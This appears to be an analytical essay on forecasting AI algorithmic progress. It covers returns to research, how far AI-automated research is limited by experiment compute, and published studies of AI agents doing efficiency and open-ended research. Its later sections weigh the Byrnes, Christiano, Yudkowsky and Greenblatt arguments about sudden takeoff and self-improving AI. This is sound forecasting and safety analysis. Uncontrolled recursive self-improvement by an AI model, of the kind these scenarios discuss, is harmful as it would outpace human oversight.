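The reinforcement learning figure concerns how much practice a system needs to learn a task, not how much compute. Only the chess estimate uses a detailed series. For each of the other fields, the researchers had a single figure for total progress and measured effort by counting the people who had published on the subject. The SAT figure is especially rough. The researchers took the finding that software had helped at least as much as hardware, assumed that hardware doubles every two years, and used the same rate for software.

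Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the effort put into it grew 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full record. The other fields have too little data to show whether their estimates contain an error of that size. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses returns of 1.25 for software, with a λ of 0.4, and treats the difficulty parameter as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

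Epoch AI gives one reason to raise estimates of the returns to AI research and one reason to lower them. Existing estimates are usually based on efficiency rising 3× a year. If the true rate is 10×, returns are about twice as high, because ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3. But some of the measured gain came from training larger models with methods that researchers had already found, and the estimates count it as a result of new research. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, growth in compute increased the Transformer's advantage by 63% a year, which is about half of a 2.7× yearly gain on a logarithmic scale. Leaving that out would roughly halve the estimated returns.

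Returns to research describe average progress much better than they describe jumps. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues used a model that allows for jumps, but its simulations rarely produced one that large. When they fitted the model only to data from before the jump, it became almost the same as a model without jumps. A forecaster who had done the same in 2019 would have estimated the returns to research fairly well but given the jump almost no chance.

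### Whether the time between advances stays constant

In his defence of Lindy's rule on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considers the objection that the next paradigm will be harder to find than the last. He answers that fields also gain researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. If each advance is d times as hard as the one before, the number of researchers must grow by a factor of d^(1/λ) between advances to keep that time constant. With d = 3 and λ = 0.5, the field needs nine times as many researchers for each new advance. If advances come every nine years, the number of researchers must grow by 28% a year.

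The returns to research give the required growth for a whole field. The table uses three of the estimates above and shows how fast research effort must grow each year to keep up a given pace of progress:

| Returns to research | One 10× jump every nine years and nothing else | 1.57× a year | 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess) | 36% | 73% | 279% |
| 1.44 (computer vision) | 19% | 37% | 115% |
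| 3.54 (SAT solvers) | 7% | 14% | 36% |

Some of the historical record fits Alexander's claim. Mathematicians have solved famous conjectures at a fairly constant rate even though there are many more mathematicians now, so each mathematician's chance of solving a given conjecture has presumably fallen. This may be partly because the conjectures still open are the hardest ones. American productivity and research effort also both kept growing exponentially, although it is unclear how much of the productivity growth came from research.

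Textbook algorithms fit less well, because improvements became rarer after the 1970s even though computer science was not shrinking. The yearly rates that Sherry and Thompson calculated also suggest that difficulty rises steeply. The chance of moving from cubic to quadratic time was 1.55%, while the chance of moving from quadratic to linear time was only 0.5%. The second step was therefore about a third as likely, though both save a factor of n. This comparison may overstate the increase in difficulty, because some problems have no linear-time solution and others improved to O(n log n) instead.

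Alexander's landmarks are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years apart. The intervals could have shortened because the number of researchers grew faster than the difficulty of making advances, or because he remembered recent advances more easily and included less important ones.

Alexander writes that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace but gives no figure. Estimates by Erdil and colleagues imply that the number of people publishing on deep learning for vision grew by about 89% a year from 2012 to 2022, and on reinforcement learning by about 58% a year from 2015 to 2019. Growth was only 8–9% a year in SAT and linear programming. At the returns estimated for vision, growth of 58–89% is more than enough to sustain a 1.57× yearly gain but not enough for 3×. Whether AI's recent growth fits Alexander's claim therefore depends on the rate of progress, and measurements of that rate are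 too uncertain to settle the question.

These subfields also grew quickly from a very small base. Erdil and colleagues warn that when a field is new, a narrow count of researchers can grow much faster than a broad one. Such growth can't last, because a field that grows 89% a year becomes almost 600 times larger in a decade. If growth fell to 20% a year and returns stayed at 1.44, the yearly efficiency gain would eventually fall to 1.3×. Forecasters who expect more researchers to bring more breakthroughs should therefore ask whether the number of researchers will keep growing as fast as it has.

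### Discoveries that have to wait

With more researchers, the field finds refinements sooner, such as a better learning-rate schedule or a slightly different arrangement of layers, because the materials already exist and the work is mostly trying things. Other discoveries need something that doesn't exist yet, such as a dataset, a faster chip or a larger model. Until it exists, their hazard rate is close to zero no matter how many people are looking.

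Suppose a discovery needs hardware that will arrive in six years, and today's researchers would then take four years on average to make the discovery. The expected wait is ten years. Ten times as many researchers, with no duplicated work, would cut the average search to 0.4 years and the expected wait to 6.4 years. Adding more researchers can't reduce the wait below six years unless they also make the hardware available sooner.

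Epoch AI suggests that training with human feedback and training models to reason were discoveries that depended on scale. Both would probably have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, but they became important at the scale of GPT-4 and its successors. The ideas existed in some form earlier, but researchers needed large models to see whether they worked. A bigger field in 2019 might have produced more papers on these ideas without making them useful any sooner.

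When many people independently make the same discovery within a few months, this suggests that a precondition had recently arrived and that plenty of people were ready to use it. A single discovery that anyone could have made ten years earlier suggests that nobody had been looking. For a possible future breakthrough, a forecaster can ask whether a competent team could test the idea with what it has now. The number of researchers matters if it could; otherwise, she should forecast when the missing precondition will arrive. For large experiments, that precondition is often computing power, which needs a separate adjustment.

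### Changing the base rate

Forecasters should adjust the base rate only for growth in the number of researchers beyond what the rate already reflects. The technologies in AI Impacts' collection also gained researchers over time, so its rates include the effect of ordinary growth. Multiplying those rates by the whole increase in AI researchers would count part of that increase twice.

A forecaster using a rule based on elapsed time can measure that time in research effort instead of years. Lindy's rule gave a 25% chance of a successor to the Transformer within three years. Suppose the number of researchers has grown by 20% a year since 2017 and will continue to do so, and that λ is 0.5. The past nine years then contain the equivalent of 6.1 years of effort at today's level, and the next three will contain the equivalent of 3.5. The chance rises to 3.5/(6.1 + 3.5), or about 36%. It would be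 29% with growth of 8% a year and 53% with growth of 58%. These figures don't account for rising difficulty or missing preconditions. If difficulty has risen as fast as effective effort, the chance returns to 25%.

A generous case gives an upper limit on the adjustment to a base rate expressed as a hazard rate. Suppose the field has ten times as many researchers as it had on average during the record, λ is 0.5, and difficulty has not risen. The rate for refinements is then 3.2 times the original. If half of large discoveries have to wait for a precondition, the rate for that half doesn't change, and the combined rate is 2.1 times the original. If the next discovery that doesn't have to wait is also three times as hard, the combined rate is almost exactly the original. With the same increase in difficulty but no growth in researchers, it falls to two thirds of the original. The figure of half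 is a guess, since nobody has measured how many large discoveries had to wait.

A reasonable default is therefore to leave the base rate alone, to double it at most, and to cut it by no more than about a third. The forecaster should apply the multiplier m to the rate and not to the probability, so a probability P becomes

1 − (1 − P)^m

A 25% chance over three years becomes 44% when the rate doubles and 17% when it falls by a third. A larger change needs specific evidence, such as the recent release of a dataset that several teams had been waiting for.

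## Adjusting for experiment compute and automated research

Researchers test a training method by training models with it, so adding researchers helps less when computing power doesn't grow with them. This problem is growing now that AI systems do part of the research, because a company can start more copies of a program much faster than it can build data centres. A forecaster has to estimate how much extra research labour, human or automated, can raise the hazard rate while experiment compute grows more slowly.

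### Why a better method can fail a small test

A method with a steeper scaling line can start out behind. In the table below, the old method's excess loss falls with the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to the LSTM, and the new method's with the one they fitted to the Transformer. The crossing point at 10²⁰ FLOP is invented, and the units make the excess loss there equal to 1. (The real Transformer was ahead in much smaller runs.)

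| Training compute | Old method's excess loss | New method's excess loss | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.36 | 1.53 | 0.28× |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1× |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.73 | 0.65 | 3.6× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.54 | 0.42 | 13× |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.40 | 0.28 | 48× |

A team that tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would find that the new method needed 3.6 times as much compute as the old one, and would probably drop it. A more careful team could run both methods at several sizes, notice the gap closing and extrapolate. But that takes more runs, and a badly chosen learning rate can easily hide the trend.

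Larger experiments also let researchers recognise a scale-dependent improvement with less judgement. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a terrible implementation would then obviously beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times better, even if a good one might be 1,000 times better.

### How much compute past innovations used

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used for every experiment in the paper that introduced it. The Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Three years later, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 7,500 times as much compute.

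About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter used almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations and researchers could check them without training whole models. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads training across machines, took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

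These figures may understate how much compute limits progress, because they count every innovation equally, however much efficiency it added. If the largest gains needed the largest experiments, as the University of Chicago review found, half of the innovations could represent much less than half of the progress. Barnett also counts only the first paper on each idea. He leaves out failed attempts and, in many cases, the later work that showed the method still helped in large models. A small lab that can invent a method may not be able to do that later work.

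Among innovations that used a noticeable amount of compute, compute use grew 2.53× a year (95% interval: 1.86 to 3.38). Barnett extrapolates this trend to a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. The largest training runs have grown faster, at 4–5× a year, so the typical published experiment has shrunk relative to the frontier by roughly 40–50% a year. Researchers who publish must therefore extrapolate further each year to guess how their methods would perform in a frontier model.

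### Whether researchers can replace compute

The research production function used earlier has a single input, research effort I. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build that effort from two inputs:

I = (γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute, L is research labour (by people or AI systems), and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ%.

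With compute fixed and γ at one half, extra labour has the following effects:

| σ | Effort with 10× the labour | Effort with 100× the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× |

When σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling. At 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies responded by giving each employee much more of it. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that labour and compute can easily replace each other.

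But frontier models were growing too, and researchers may need to test ideas at close to frontier size. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which K is the number of near-frontier training runs that a company's research compute is enough for. Such runs became more expensive relative to researchers. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, hiring more researchers adds nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

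We can't tell from the data which version is right. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed over time, the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong. Their assumption also puts the same compute figures on both sides of the near-frontier regression, so its very close fit is weak evidence.

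*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways to cope with a shortage of compute, including experiments that use less of it and better extrapolation from small experiments. Extrapolation could help a great deal, because a team that can reliably predict a frontier result from runs a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. More efficient training helps less than one might expect, because developers usually use the saved compute to train a more capable frontier model, which then requires larger experiments.

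A company could measure σ directly by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, though this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Research with fixed compute

Scale-dependent methods bring smaller gains if training runs stop growing, whatever the value of σ. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that this effect might halve the returns to research. That could be enough to stop automated research from accelerating unless compute also grows.

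Slow past progress at a fixed amount of compute may, however, be too pessimistic a guide to future progress. If each new scale of compute makes new methods worth finding, we can learn little from the record about methods at scales researchers haven't reached. Forethought suggests that research at 10³² FLOP might turn up many methods that nobody could have recognised at 10²⁷. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that past discoveries may favour large runs because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited them. Researchers who expected their compute to stay fixed would look for other methods, as academic labs already do to some extent.

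Data could also be a bottleneck. Forethought thinks a shortage would slow automated research without stopping it, since experiments can reuse the same data. It raises two concerns. First, developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts, but an AI system that had passed human level would have to produce better data by itself. Second, new methods would lack the millions of tutorials, posts and code examples from which today's systems learned about Transformers, so automated researchers would at first be worse at using them.

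Forethought argues that these obstacles would slow every stage by about the same proportion. Each step might take 50% longer, but later steps could still be faster than earlier ones. Nobody has measured whether the slowdown stays constant. The lack of written material matters more for forecasting a jump, because it would hinder AI researchers most with methods that differ greatly from current ones.

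### What AI systems now do in efficiency research

The largest figures come from tasks with a fixed goal and a quick automatic check. For each model it releases, Anthropic gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

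Anthropic cautions that 52× is not a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. A faster program may also use the chips better without reducing the number of operations. The comparison between models is still informative. Within a year, Claude went from slightly below the human benchmark to far above it on the same kind of task.

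Public contests are harder because many people have already found the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants use eight H100s to train a small language model to a set loss on web text as fast as they can. They have cut the time from 45 minutes in June 2024 to under three minutes. By April 2026, METR (2026) had counted four recent contributions credited to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

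In July 2026, METR (2026) used the contest to compare what agents and people achieve on the same budget. It proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents. Human labour cost very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. The news site The Decoder reports horizons in the low thousands of dollars, compared with about $250,000 of human effort over the whole contest. At $2,500 per 1%, people would achieve an improvement of only about 1% on a budget equal to the horizon.

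The agents' spending curve comes from a single run, and METR didn't test the newer Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI company Prime Intellect has reported that its agents beat a human baseline on the speedrun after a large automated search. METR's result is therefore good evidence that some agents run out of ideas quickly, but weak evidence about the best current ones.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms more broadly. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the search continues from the programs that do best. Whitfill and Wu report that its discoveries cut the training time of large language models by 1%. That is valuable to a company that spends billions on training, but making training ten times faster would take about 229 successive savings of that size.

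### Tuning existing code and discovering new methods

These results mostly show that AI systems are good at tuning. The agent worked toward a goal someone else had chosen, got its score quickly, and could make progress through many small trials. Finding something like the Transformer requires choosing a question, deciding which evidence would answer it, and persisting with an idea that may look ordinary in early tests.

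Tuning also has limits that discovery may not have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an example in which training depends on two processes and AI systems can improve only one. If each process uses half of the compute, eliminating the compute used by one gives a 2× gain. Progress would speed up briefly and then slow down.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and received a paper's central question but not its findings. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate credits for experiments. The paper's original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

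The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, then dropped them after tests on small hand-picked or artificial datasets. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. When automated reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar results.

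Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewers knew an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a tiny sample. Still, rejecting an idea after an inadequate small test is a mistake that would cause an agent to miss a scale-dependent improvement.

Anthropic reports a more favourable result from AI safety research, in which its agents studied how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the small test overstated how well the method works at scale, the reverse of the error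 in the crossing-lines example.

Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly. It asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction. An AI judge that knew how the session ended preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. AI systems may therefore be more useful for catching mistakes than for improving on good research decisions.

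### Whether AI is accelerating research overall

Anthropic's figures are smaller for measures closer to research output. The speed-up on the training-code task was 52×, but engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a 4× increase in output compared with working without AI models, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The company has also found that human code review now limits how fast it can work.

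*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) compares such figures with what a self-sustaining acceleration would require, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 17% more effective compute. If returns to research are 1, getting that increase from better methods takes about 17% more research effort. AI progress would then sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15% (the paper works in logarithms, which makes the percentage slightly smaller).

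Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If research output has risen 4× since then, each point has added about 9%, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching that threshold would require an increase of around tenfold over the same 16 points.

The paper calls this calculation very rough, and a different estimate of returns to research can reverse its result. The calculation assumes that efficiency and research effort both grow 3× a year. With Epoch AI's best guess of 10× for efficiency, the threshold falls to 7%, below 9%. If scale dependence halves the returns, the threshold rises to about 31%. The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on the staff's own estimate and treats a rise in output per person as an equal rise in total research effort, which also includes experiment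 compute.

The contribution per point may be rising as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds these systems much more useful than before, but it also means that they use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In October 2026, Tadepalli set out conditions for automated research to accelerate, but the model leaves out experiment compute, so the conditions apply only where compute is not the bottleneck.

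In an August 2025 study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These forecasts predate nearly all the evidence above, so they are a starting point at best.

### Moving the hazard rate

Suppose AI systems multiply research labour by ten, beyond its usual growth, while experiment compute and the largest training runs keep to their trends. With λ at 0.5, the hazard rate is multiplied by 2.1 if σ is 2.58 and by 1.3 if σ is 0.5, and doesn't change if σ is 0. With a hundred times the labour, the multipliers for the same values of σ are 6, 1.4 and 1. The uncertainty about σ matters more than the exact number of AI researchers.

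Slower growth in compute would offset some of the gain from extra labour. Training runs that grow 5× a year reach a new power of ten in compute every 1.4 years, while runs that grow 2× a year take 3.3 years. If scale-dependent discoveries are spread evenly over the powers of ten, slowing from 5× to 2× would cut their rate to 43% of the original. Suppose half of all large discoveries depend on scale, and the extra labour raises the rate of the other half 2.1-fold. The combined rate would then be only 1.3 times the original, despite ten times as many researchers. The even spread and the 50% share are both guesses.

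Research labour has probably not yet risen tenfold for this kind of work. The best-documented gains are in tuning, which brings many small improvements, so a forecaster should use them mainly to raise her estimate of the yearly trend. It seems reasonable to multiply the probability of a tenfold gain from a new method within the next year by between 1 and 1.5, which would turn a 10% chance into 10–15%. Human and AI researchers share experiment compute, so she should combine their labour before calculating this multiplier instead of adjusting separately for headcount.

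Over several years, the range should be wider in both directions, because AI systems may learn to choose research questions well and compute may grow more slowly. A multiplier of 2 or more would be easier to justify if an AI system found a new training method and independent researchers confirmed its advantage at several amounts of compute. If companies reported that a shortage of chips was holding up their agents, adding more agents would not justify raising the rate.

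## Weighing the chance of a jump unlike any in the record

The adjustments for researchers and computing power both scale a rate that comes from past discoveries. Some people expect a new kind of learning algorithm to bring a gain so large that past discoveries are a poor guide to it. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most detailed recent case. Byrnes guesses that developers could train a human-level AI from scratch with 1,000 times less compute than they were using for language models in 2022, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP if the comparison is GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵. The largest runs now use at least 5,000 times as much. A 5,000-fold efficiency gain would take almost eight years at 3× a year. Byrnes doesn't think any amount of compute would bring current methods to human level by his definition.

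### The case for a far larger jump

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), he told Liron that developers train language models on tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of data, while a person learns from only one. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack and nobody has yet discovered.

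He also argues that a new method need not follow the old trend. LSTMs and Transformers already follow different scaling lines, and a method that differed from both much more than they differ from each other could follow a line far from either.

Byrnes expects most of the work on such a method to happen while hardly anyone is paying attention. Once it did something impressive that language models can't do, he thinks reaching superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) would take 0 to 30 more person-years of research and at most two years. Language models gain useful abilities early by imitating human text, but he thinks that ties them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to develop its abilities itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing Go against itself, and the same process that took it to human level would take it further. He says somebody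 will find the method in "probably 5 to 25 years".

Long before large language models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump, but for a different reason than Byrnes. According to Byrnes, Yudkowsky thought human brains and institutions were so inefficient that an AI able to do AI research would soon far outdo them and improve itself. Byrnes expects a sharp jump even without self-improvement, because an AI that good at research would already have the missing ability.

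In an exchange with Paul Christiano published in 2022, Yudkowsky also pointed to a possible jump in a recent result. He thought EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, might refute Christiano's gradual view. But he couldn't easily find out how many frames an earlier program, MuZero, would have needed, so he couldn't tell how large the jump was. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) had already measured progress in data efficiency on Atari games, and a new result should be compared with that trend. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reported better-than-human performance on a benchmark that allows very little practice, achieved by enlarging the networks in a known type of method and refining the design. Larger networks need more computation per frame, so learning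 from less data doesn't always save training compute.

The brain's advantage may also come partly from prior knowledge. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, disputes that the brain has a much more data-efficient algorithm. People who try a new game already know about objects, movement and goals. One commenter on the essay cited a program with such knowledge built in that learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people do. Another objected that the program did not use deep learning. If people's advantage comes mostly from what they already know, copying the brain's learning algorithm would save less than Byrnes expects.

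### The case for gradual change

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that an AI revolution would be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people would improve many technologies, building on each other's improvements. If Hanson is right, AI progress is not very lumpy, because no single contribution accounts for much of the total.

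Christiano expects few jumps in anything that many people are already working hard to improve, because somebody would probably have already found any much better method within reach. He also expects weaker AI systems to have large effects on the world before anyone builds a superintelligence, so he describes a slow transition as one in which AI matters sooner. Yudkowsky (2021) called that description disingenuous, because people who hold such views usually expect those effects to be further in the future.

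In another exchange, between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger questioned what the small size of most innovations can tell us, since whether a much better algorithm exists doesn't depend on what happened with other inventions. He is right, but a forecaster who doesn't know whether one exists still has to estimate how likely it is, and past innovations are some evidence. Byrnes himself concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. His counterexamples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat, but far fewer people were probably looking for those than are now looking for better ways to train AI.

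Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects a weaker version of any new method to come first, perhaps in combination with language models, so its gains would partly merge with the existing trend. The first useful version would probably need an enormous amount of compute. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, he expects someone to use a large cluster to train a system that could automate much of AI research. Greenblatt also doubts that a method with a simple core would take little work to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they still took many years of research to develop.

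Greenblatt also disputes the lesson Byrnes draws from AlphaZero. Chess and Go programs took many years to progress from the level of ordinary players to that of the best. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in compute during AlphaZero's training raised its play by two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play would then take 30 to 300 times more compute. For AI in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top experts. If that rate held, the same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 38,000 times more compute.

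Byrnes answered that adding imitation would probably make a brain-like system worse, just as a student who automatically repeated whatever she heard would understand less than one who asked what it meant. He compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this comparison supports a more gradual picture, in which language models automate a lot of human work before a new method uses vast amounts of compute to overtake the best people.

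### AI Impacts' review of the arguments

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) examines eleven arguments for a large jump near human-level AI. AI Impacts found none of them compelling but considered the question open. The table gives the main ones:

| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|
| Humans achieve far more than other apes after little further evolution | Evolution wasn't selecting for what humans are now good at, and our success may come from sharing knowledge |
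| AI that improves AI creates a feedback loop | Feedback loops are common but rarely fast enough to become dominant |
| Intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm | People have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare |
| Developers can quickly make many copies of a finished system | The copies replace slightly worse software that is already in wide use |
| A new technology may start at a high level | If the level mattered, a broader measure would jump too |
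| The first system to match people overall will far exceed them at some skills | People can often use a machine's strengths before it can replace them |
| A small technical gain may cross a threshold that makes it much more valuable | Developers will spend more to reach the threshold, which offsets much of the gain |

The reply about thresholds partly explains Christiano's expectation. Developers who can see that an improvement would be very valuable will invest in it until the remaining gain is no longer worth much more than it costs. But they can only do this for improvements they can foresee.

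Most of these arguments concern what AI can do or how much it is worth, so they have little bearing on the training compute needed for a fixed capability. The two most relevant to efficiency are self-improvement and the single algorithm, and AI Impacts' replies to both have weakened since the review was last updated in May 2020. AI systems now do part of the research, although it is unclear whether this can sustain its own acceleration. The reply to the single-algorithm argument, about simple inventions, relies on a very low base rate. In 2018, AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps worth more than ten years of progress, but its finished investigation found 88, though that count is a loose upper bound.

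AI Impacts said it would find the single-algorithm argument compelling if there were strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple, and if very simple inventions often caused jumps. Byrnes's argument from the brain addresses only the first condition.

### One missing idea or many

Suppose new methods could eventually bring a 5,000× gain. If one idea accounts for all of it, the gain could arrive in a single jump. Two equally important ideas would bring about 71× each, five would bring 5.5× each, and twenty would bring 1.5× each. With twenty, progress would be fast for a while, but no single jump would stand out.

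Another commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm is probably a combination of innovations that help on their own, although one might provide most of the benefit. Someone else replied that researchers could still see a sudden jump. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of working machines, but if you copied a modern one piece by piece, it might not run until you added the last piece.

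One participant in the debate guessed that large jumps account for about 10% of progress on algorithmic problems that people care about, measured on a log scale. Progress in language models doesn't match that guess, since the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction supplied most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. This is closer to Byrnes's view than to Hanson's, but it doesn't show that jumps of thousands of times are likely, because even the Transformer's estimated gain was below 100× when it was introduced.

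### Whether anyone would notice a weak version

Greenblatt's argument is strongest if a partial version of a new method is already useful. The Transformer meets this condition because it clearly beats the LSTM even in tiny training runs.

The evidence from chess is mixed. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano suggested that Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump AlphaGo made, and asked whether neural networks that evaluate positions had caused a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs. They caused one in Stockfish in 2020, but its developers added the network to the existing program, much as Greenblatt expects people to combine a new method with language models.

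Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, have no useful weak version. A training method that improves faster with scale may also look worse than the old one in small tests. Byrnes adds that because language models are now so capable, a new method will struggle to attract money or attention until it can do something they can't.

Large companies adopt some methods quickly once someone shows they work, as they did with reasoning models, but mixture of experts was decades old before anyone used it in a very large language model. Specialists would therefore probably see a weak version of a new method before it became important, but someone who followed only the leading models could easily miss it.

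### A quick approach to a ceiling or a long series of gains

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes describes two views. The first is that researchers soon get close to the best efficiency a method allows with the available data and hardware, so later large gains have to come from a different method. The second is that progress comes from a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together multiply efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes leans towards the first view and thinks the history of language models weakly supports it, because he credits changes to the core learning method with less than a 10× gain since the Transformer. The small-scale experiments by Gundlach and colleagues also lend it some support.

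Other evidence, including Patel and Han's large gain from better data and the fast catch-up rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, points to a long series. A commenter on an earlier version of Byrnes's essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that it left out human feedback and training for reasoning. These methods let a much smaller model match a larger one trained without them, so the commenter thought they should count as efficiency gains.

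In a July 2026 addition to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that any long series of gains comes from language models' reliance on large amounts of data and compute, and that brain-like AI wouldn't share that reliance. Experiments would also be faster if each run needed little compute. But this argument works only if the new method needs little data and compute, which is part of what he is trying to show.

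Solver software doesn't settle the question either, because mixed integer programming kept improving fast for many years while linear programming slowed sharply. In language models, the core architecture may have quickly neared its limit while data and later training kept improving. A forecaster shouldn't be confident that a new method would follow either pattern. Forethought also considers the scale dependence of past gains weak evidence against using past progress to infer the size of future progress.

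### A new method that continues the old trend

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues, without relying on Lindy's rule, that new methods have mattered because they let progress continue when an older method stopped turning extra compute into better results. As long as language models still benefit from scale, the leading companies have little reason to risk a different approach. If progress stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried proposals they already had, after which progress would resume from the same point at about the same rate. Even someone who expects a new paradigm could therefore extrapolate the current trend.

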